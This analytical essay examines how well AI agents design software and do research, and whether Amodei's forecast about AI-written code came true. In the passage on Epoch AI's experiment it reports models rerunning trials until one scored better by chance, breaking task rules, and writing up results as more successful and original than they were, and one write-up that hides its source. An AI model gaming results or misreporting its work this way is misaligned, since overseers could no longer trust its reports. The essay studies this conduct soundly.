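By January 2026 many programmers had built some kind of agent orchestrator. The best known was Gas Town, which the veteran programmer Steve Yegge released around New Year, at almost the same time as Dogan's test. *Welcome to Gas Town* (Yegge, 2026) describes the system as a remedy for the tedium of running many copies of Claude Code at once, when work gets lost and it is hard to track which agent is doing what.

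A user called vessenes, who spent about 15 hours with Gas Town, described its structure in gmays's discussion *Welcome to Gas Town*. A "mayor" agent is in charge, a "deacon" runs operations, and a "witness" keeps track of what is true. Many coding agents do the work, and a single "refinery" agent merges all their changes. The refinery closely resembles AX's single controller, since both prevent agents from overwriting each other's work.

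Claude probably didn't learn this from Gas Town. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, so its training data can't have included a program that came out around New Year, although Claude Code can search the web. But Claude could have learned from earlier systems. *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town* lists LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen, three toolkits for building agents, as sources of variations on the same idea.

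The underlying techniques are much older. In *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* (davidbarker, 2026), a February discussion, a user called bonesss compared agent orchestrators to Akka, a toolkit for programs made of many independent parts that send each other messages. Another user mentioned Erlang, a language Ericsson developed in the 1980s for telephone exchanges. Erlang programs have supervisors, which watch other processes and restart them when they fail, much as the retailer's orchestrator replaces agent B. Training on public code would have exposed any model to many examples.

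Several people in that discussion had built orchestrators independently. One called it "just an obvious next step". Another, isoprophlex, had made a small version days before the excitement over Gas Town, with a shared file for messages between agents and a second file to stop two agents from writing at once. A third reported that an internal hackathon in August 2025 and an Amazon cloud event had led everyone to the same conclusions. They were describing their ideas in hindsight, when those ideas were bound to seem obvious, but isoprophlex's account is specific enough to be fairly convincing.

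A sceptic in the discussion asked why nobody had such a system a year earlier if it was so easy. One answer was that the models of early 2025 weren't good enough. The user bcrosby95 replied that the high-level idea was obvious, but producing something usable was hard.

The public designs also differed. According to *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, Yegge put no decision logic into ordinary code, so an agent has to make every decision, at a cost, whereas AX's controller is an ordinary program. Anthropic's feature for teams of agents, the subject of the February discussion, let agents claim tasks safely. But its documentation warned that two agents editing the same file would overwrite each other's work, so users had to divide the files between agents themselves.

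Yegge had to explore too, even though he had no committee to satisfy. In *The Future of Coding Agents*, he recalls stepping away from Temporal, a powerful public system for running long jobs, because his tool needed something lighter. His next version became one large, tangled program. He decided that he should have been trying to run more agents instead of making them better. He began a third version in late November 2025 and wrote that Gas Town had all the features of the first two with a tiny fraction of the code.

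Yegge thought he had "finally got it right", but Gas Town didn't last. In an August passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Yegge wrote that he had only ever used Gas Town to build itself. He said it had worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6 but "fell apart at the seams" with Opus 4.7, largely because the new model always kept adjusting Gas Town before doing any real work. He said the system had other problems too.

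Most of the parts of a good orchestrator were therefore common knowledge by January 2026, but programmers didn't agree on how to combine them. In May, *Google's Agent Executor Takes on the Hard Part of Agentic AI* still described running agents reliably in production as "a mess". A model could have assembled a sensible toy version from public knowledge alone, but knowing that this version was the right one for Google required information about Google that wasn't in the training data.

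### Epoch AI's test with a hidden answer

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI that tested how much knowing the answer helps an agent, though on AI research rather than orchestrators. Epoch asked agents to invent a training technique for language models that would beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently published such a technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

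Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye corrected for the slowdown and excluded gains that broke the task's rules, and Sol seems to have achieved that 15% by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look more successful and more original than they were.

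OpenAI and Anthropic then released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the experiment by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it still scored below the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several disappointing results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it too failed to match the published score.

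Knowing the answer evidently helped Astra, which supports yodon's suspicion about Dogan's prompt. But Astra was also a newer model than Sol, so part of its lead may have come from greater ability. Carrying out the idea was also difficult, since even the models that knew about SDPO couldn't fully reproduce it. In Dogan's case, though, Claude Code had no apparent trouble building a toy version once it had a design.

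Dogan said that Claude Code "was able to come up with" the pattern, but she couldn't tell from the prototype whether it had reasoned its way to the architecture or remembered it from a public project. Similarly, someone who read only Astra's write-up could have thought that Astra invented the method, because the write-up never mentioned SDPO, although Astra had searched the code for that name. A remembered design works just as well for most practical purposes, but the distinction matters for predicting what will happen on a problem that nobody has solved in public.

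### Questions without hints

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to Pfungst's. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their research questions "without hinting at promising paths". One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for analyzing tables receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. Those researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would for a major conference.

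They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The people who wrote these questions knew their own answers, just as Dogan knew hers, but that didn't help the agents. QuadmasterXLII's claim therefore needs qualifying, because a questioner's knowledge can help only if some of it gets into the question or the conversation, and these question writers had tried to keep theirs out.

Both sets of authors noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents still failed. They tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The agent working on personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when it had found some encouraging results with its first method. The other tried a handful of signals, found that none worked and concluded that no working signal existed, which one author called "a huge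 leap".

AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later raised, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have changed their approach. They did, however, handle nearly all of the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments.

If agents have the same strengths and weaknesses in software design, Claude Code could easily have listed the designs that Google's team considered and built any of them, but it would have had much more trouble finding out which ones were worth keeping. Dogan's colleagues had spent the year finding that out, which is why her phrase "the best ideas that survived" matters so much. Someone who gives an agent the surviving ideas has already done the step where Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed.

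The evidence is limited because there were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. But nearly all the same failures appeared when the researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Neither this study nor Epoch AI's used Opus 4.5, but both used newer models than Dogan did.

### How far research resembles software design

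Building a toy orchestrator is much easier than either research task because it can be done entirely with old techniques. A research paper has to contain something new, and SDPO was an improvement that nobody had published before. Prime Intellect gave several models a research task without internet access. It found that none produced a fundamentally new method and that the winning ingredients all resembled existing ones. That is disappointing for research, but a software team would be happy with a good combination of proven parts.

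Dogan also set a lower standard for success, since she needed only a prototype she considered decent, while the research agents had to beat a strong method or meet a demanding conference's standards. Poor results in those studies are therefore weak evidence that Claude Code needed her team's knowledge to build a toy version. It might well have succeeded with three paragraphs written by someone competent outside the team.

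Choosing an orchestrator for all of Google is more like research. Nobody could look up which design would suit the company's teams, and the engineers had to decide what to measure and when a disappointing test justified dropping an idea. An agent that gives up after five hours might discard the best design after a test with three agents, then write a confident report about the one that was left. Dogan could catch such a mistake in January because she had already seen how the alternatives turned out.

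## Dario Amodei's prediction about AI-written code

Dario Amodei forecast in March 2025 that AI would soon write almost all code, but that people would still do some jobs, including choosing a design. The AI commentator Rohan Paul tied Dogan's post to that forecast. Her post was about how fast AI had written one program, which is different from the share of code it would write. The two are easy to connect because a tool that can reproduce a year's work in an hour sounds like one that could soon write everything else.

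### The forecast of March 2025

Amodei made the forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Its president, Mike Froman, had asked whether AI would let people do more or leave them idle on a basic income. Amodei answered with the example of programming. He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

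Counting from that evening, Amodei's prediction meant that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and essentially all code by 10 March 2026. He sounded surer of the first part ("I think we'll be there") than of the second. Three days later, a photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) left out this difference, stating only that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year.

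Amodei added that the programmer would still have to specify what the program is for, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to existing code, and use common sense to judge whether a design is secure. In the retailer's case, a person would decide that no order may go through twice, and the AI would write the code that numbers the orders.

Amodei expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they still had these pieces to do. He said AI systems would eventually take over "all those little islands" too. He gave no date for that in programming, but earlier in the conversation he had said, with 70% or 80% confidence, that in two to four years models would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer.

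The objection that typing code is a small part of a programmer's job does not contradict Amodei's forecast, because he said much the same thing immediately after making it.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he was thinking of Anthropic. But Froman had asked about jobs across the economy, so most of the audience probably heard a claim about code in general.

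### Whether it came true

Amodei defended the forecast in October 2025, about a month after the latest date he had given for AI writing 90% of code, in a conversation with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes Amodei as saying that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. He added that teams were roughly ten times more productive. He said Anthropic still needed just as many engineers because they now reviewed code, supervised the AI and worked on the hard problems.

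This claim was already narrower than the one most people had heard in March, since companies that work closely with Anthropic are presumably keener on AI than the average employer. Amodei narrowed it further when Benioff pressed him, and the magazine reports that the 90% applied to most teams at Anthropic. The figure for the whole company could be much lower. If AI writes 90% of the code on six of ten equally productive teams and 30% on the other four, it writes 66% of the company's code.

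*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, generously read the forecast as applying only to Anthropic and still judged that it hadn't come true. It measured AI's share of the code that programmers commit, meaning save to a project's shared code. One reader replied that low-value code was unlikely to raise that share much, arguing that programmers at good companies answer for what they submit, so worthless code could explain a high AI share only if Anthropic's standards had fallen a long way.

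By January 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, had made a stronger claim than Amodei's. Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny wrote on X that Claude had written 100% of his code for over two months, and that he hadn't made even small edits by hand. He had submitted 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. He put the share for the rest of Anthropic at "pretty much 100%". If he was right, the second half of Amodei's forecast had come true at Anthropic more than a month early.

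Anthropic's own count of merged code doesn't support Cherny's January figure of "pretty much 100%", and it is better evidence than his post. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase. The figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June paper on how AI is speeding up its work. The share should not have dropped from nearly 100% into the eighties between January and May. Cherny may have been counting code that never reached production, or generalizing from the engineers around him, who build Claude Code and use it all day.

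John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had put the forecast in his calendar so he could laugh at it a year later. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), he decided that Amodei "wasn't exactly right", but only because he had been too facile. Gruber thought the 90% figure might well be true if one simply counted lines of code.

AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*, which marked the same anniversary, was harsher. It said the forecast had done badly by industry-wide numbers, because AI generated about 25% of new code at Google and 30% at Microsoft. That may be correct, but these figures don't establish it. The Google figure dates from late 2024, before Amodei made the forecast, and the Microsoft figure dates from mid-2025, when the forecast's three-to-six-month window was only beginning to close.

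In February 2026, METR cited an estimate that Claude Code authored about 4% of commits on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. The estimate covers only one tool and misses AI code that programmers paste in and commit under their own names. It also counts a one-line fix the same as ten thousand new lines.

AI was almost certainly not writing 90% of the world's code by September 2025, the first deadline in Amodei's prediction. If it had been, he would hardly have needed to defend himself a month later by pointing to Anthropic and some of its partners. The share of Anthropic's own merged code written by AI was apparently still below 90% eight months after the deadline, since the company would probably not have reported "more than 80%" if it had reached 90%.

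Amodei was still much closer to right than anyone who had expected little to change. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% within fifteen months.

### Lines written and lines merged

Much of this dispute comes from people dividing by different totals. Suppose that in one month an AI writes 9,000 lines of throwaway scripts, such as a program that renames some files once and then gets deleted. The company also merges 1,000 lines into its product, of which the AI wrote 500 and people wrote the other 500. The AI's share of all lines is

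$$\frac{9{,}000 + 500}{9{,}000 + 1{,}000} = 95\%$$

but its share of merged lines is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. Amodei could point to the first figure and a critic to the second, and neither would have made a mistake.

The first figure is also easy to raise. Few programmers would spend an afternoon writing a script to save ten minutes, but many will ask an agent for one. If the AI had written only 1,000 lines of scripts that month, its share of all lines would have been 75%, and the product would have been the same. The month of code that Maganti threw away would also count toward the first figure but not the second.

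Measures of merged code are also inflated. Kwa (2026), a note by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If an engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day now merges 800, and Claude writes 80% of them, the engineer still writes 160 lines a day, more than the 100 they wrote without help.

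That is hard to believe of a company where some engineers have stopped writing code by hand. The two figures may cover different sets of code, and "more than 80%" may mean well over 80%. But if people kept writing their old 100 lines a day and Claude added 700, Claude's share would still be 87.5%. A high share therefore doesn't mean that AI has taken over that share of the work people used to do.

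The increase in programmers' output with AI looks smaller as code gets closer to users. DeLong, in *Programmer "Productivity"*, quotes figures from John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* on programmers using AI. They created or edited almost 300% more files and submitted 150% more work for review, but full software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise at all.

### What Dogan's hour adds

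Dogan's post came almost four months after the latest date Amodei gave for AI writing 90% of code and about two months before his date for essentially all code, so it was natural to read it as a progress report on his forecast. Fortune (2026) made a similar connection in February, when it mentioned her one-hour claim in an article on Cherny's view that the job title of software engineer could start to disappear by the end of the year.

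Dogan's claim is weak evidence about Amodei's prediction because it concerns how fast an agent can write code, while he predicted what share of code AI would write. An agent could write 90% of a company's code without saving any time if engineers spent the time they gained checking its work. Even if an agent can build an orchestrator in an hour, it could still write a tiny share of the world's code because most programmers haven't tried it yet.

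Her test was also bound to produce a share of AI-written code near 100%, because she was evaluating Claude Code and let it write the whole program. The same kind of test would have produced a similar share with the weaker agents of 2024. To measure the share at Google, someone would have to count the code that all of its engineers produced. Dogan's prototype would have added nothing to a count of merged code, since Google didn't allow Claude Code for internal work at the time.

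The post removes one possible objection to the forecast. AI could never have written 90% of code if agents could write only short, simple functions, but an agent built a decent toy orchestrator, which is well beyond that.

Dogan's result may be more relevant to the tasks Amodei said people would still have to do, which he called little islands. Design was one of them, and Dogan reported that Claude Code made good design choices from a very minimal description. If her prompt really left those choices open, the agent had begun to take on one of these tasks ten months after Amodei spoke, though on a fairly conventional kind of software. Her prototype didn't test the others, since she wrote the description herself, the program didn't have to fit any of Google's code, and she reported no check of its security.

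### How METR measured the pace at Anthropic

Anthropic is the best place to compare the share of code written by AI with the pace of progress, because people have measured both there. From August to October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying how fast the company was improving its models. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR reports the result in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny summarizes the figures in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

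METR didn't count lines of code to get its estimate. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and compared how steeply the scores rose in two periods:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

METR's main estimate is that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the second period as in the first, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR judged overall, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

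The dates show that the share of code written by AI is only loosely connected to the pace of progress. Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing, by Amodei's account, 90% of it on most teams by October 2025. Nearly all of that rise came during METR's first period, which serves as the baseline for the normal pace. Some delay is expected, since code written in September may go into a model released in spring. But further increases in the share can hardly have driven much of what followed, because a team at 90% can gain only ten more points.

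METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is a separate figure from Claude's 80% of merged code. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, but it was much less sure about AI's part, and Anthropic's employees disagreed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one researcher credited AI with letting people try experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

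Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment and was free to draw its own conclusions, so its estimate deserves more trust than one from Anthropic. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the part about AI.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier survey, published in May, METR (2026) had found that people reported working about three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for such a gap is that people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before, such as writing throwaway scripts.

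A twelvefold speedup for employees and a twofold speedup in how fast the models improve could both be right. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, tries to connect them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises her guess to about ten times, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when everyone works faster.

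Kwa worked in the other direction, from lines of code to researchers. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that code and other work matter equally to the result. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher

$$\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$$

times as productive. (Amdahl's law would cap the gain at two, but Kwa lets extra code make up for some of the other work.) His central estimate was lower, about 2.5, because AI's code may be wordier and less useful. A colleague at METR thought that only about 2.5 times as much of the code might be real, in which case the same formula gives 1.6.

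Kwa was writing about the spring and counting only help with coding, while Cotra was writing about October and counting everything, so their answers needn't match. But 1.6 and 10 are very far apart. Researchers with good data on one company still can't reliably estimate how much faster it works from the amount of code AI writes there, so nobody should expect a reliable estimate from one engineer's weekend.

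As of October 2026, Anthropic still needed people for some of the work Amodei expected AI to take over. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon.
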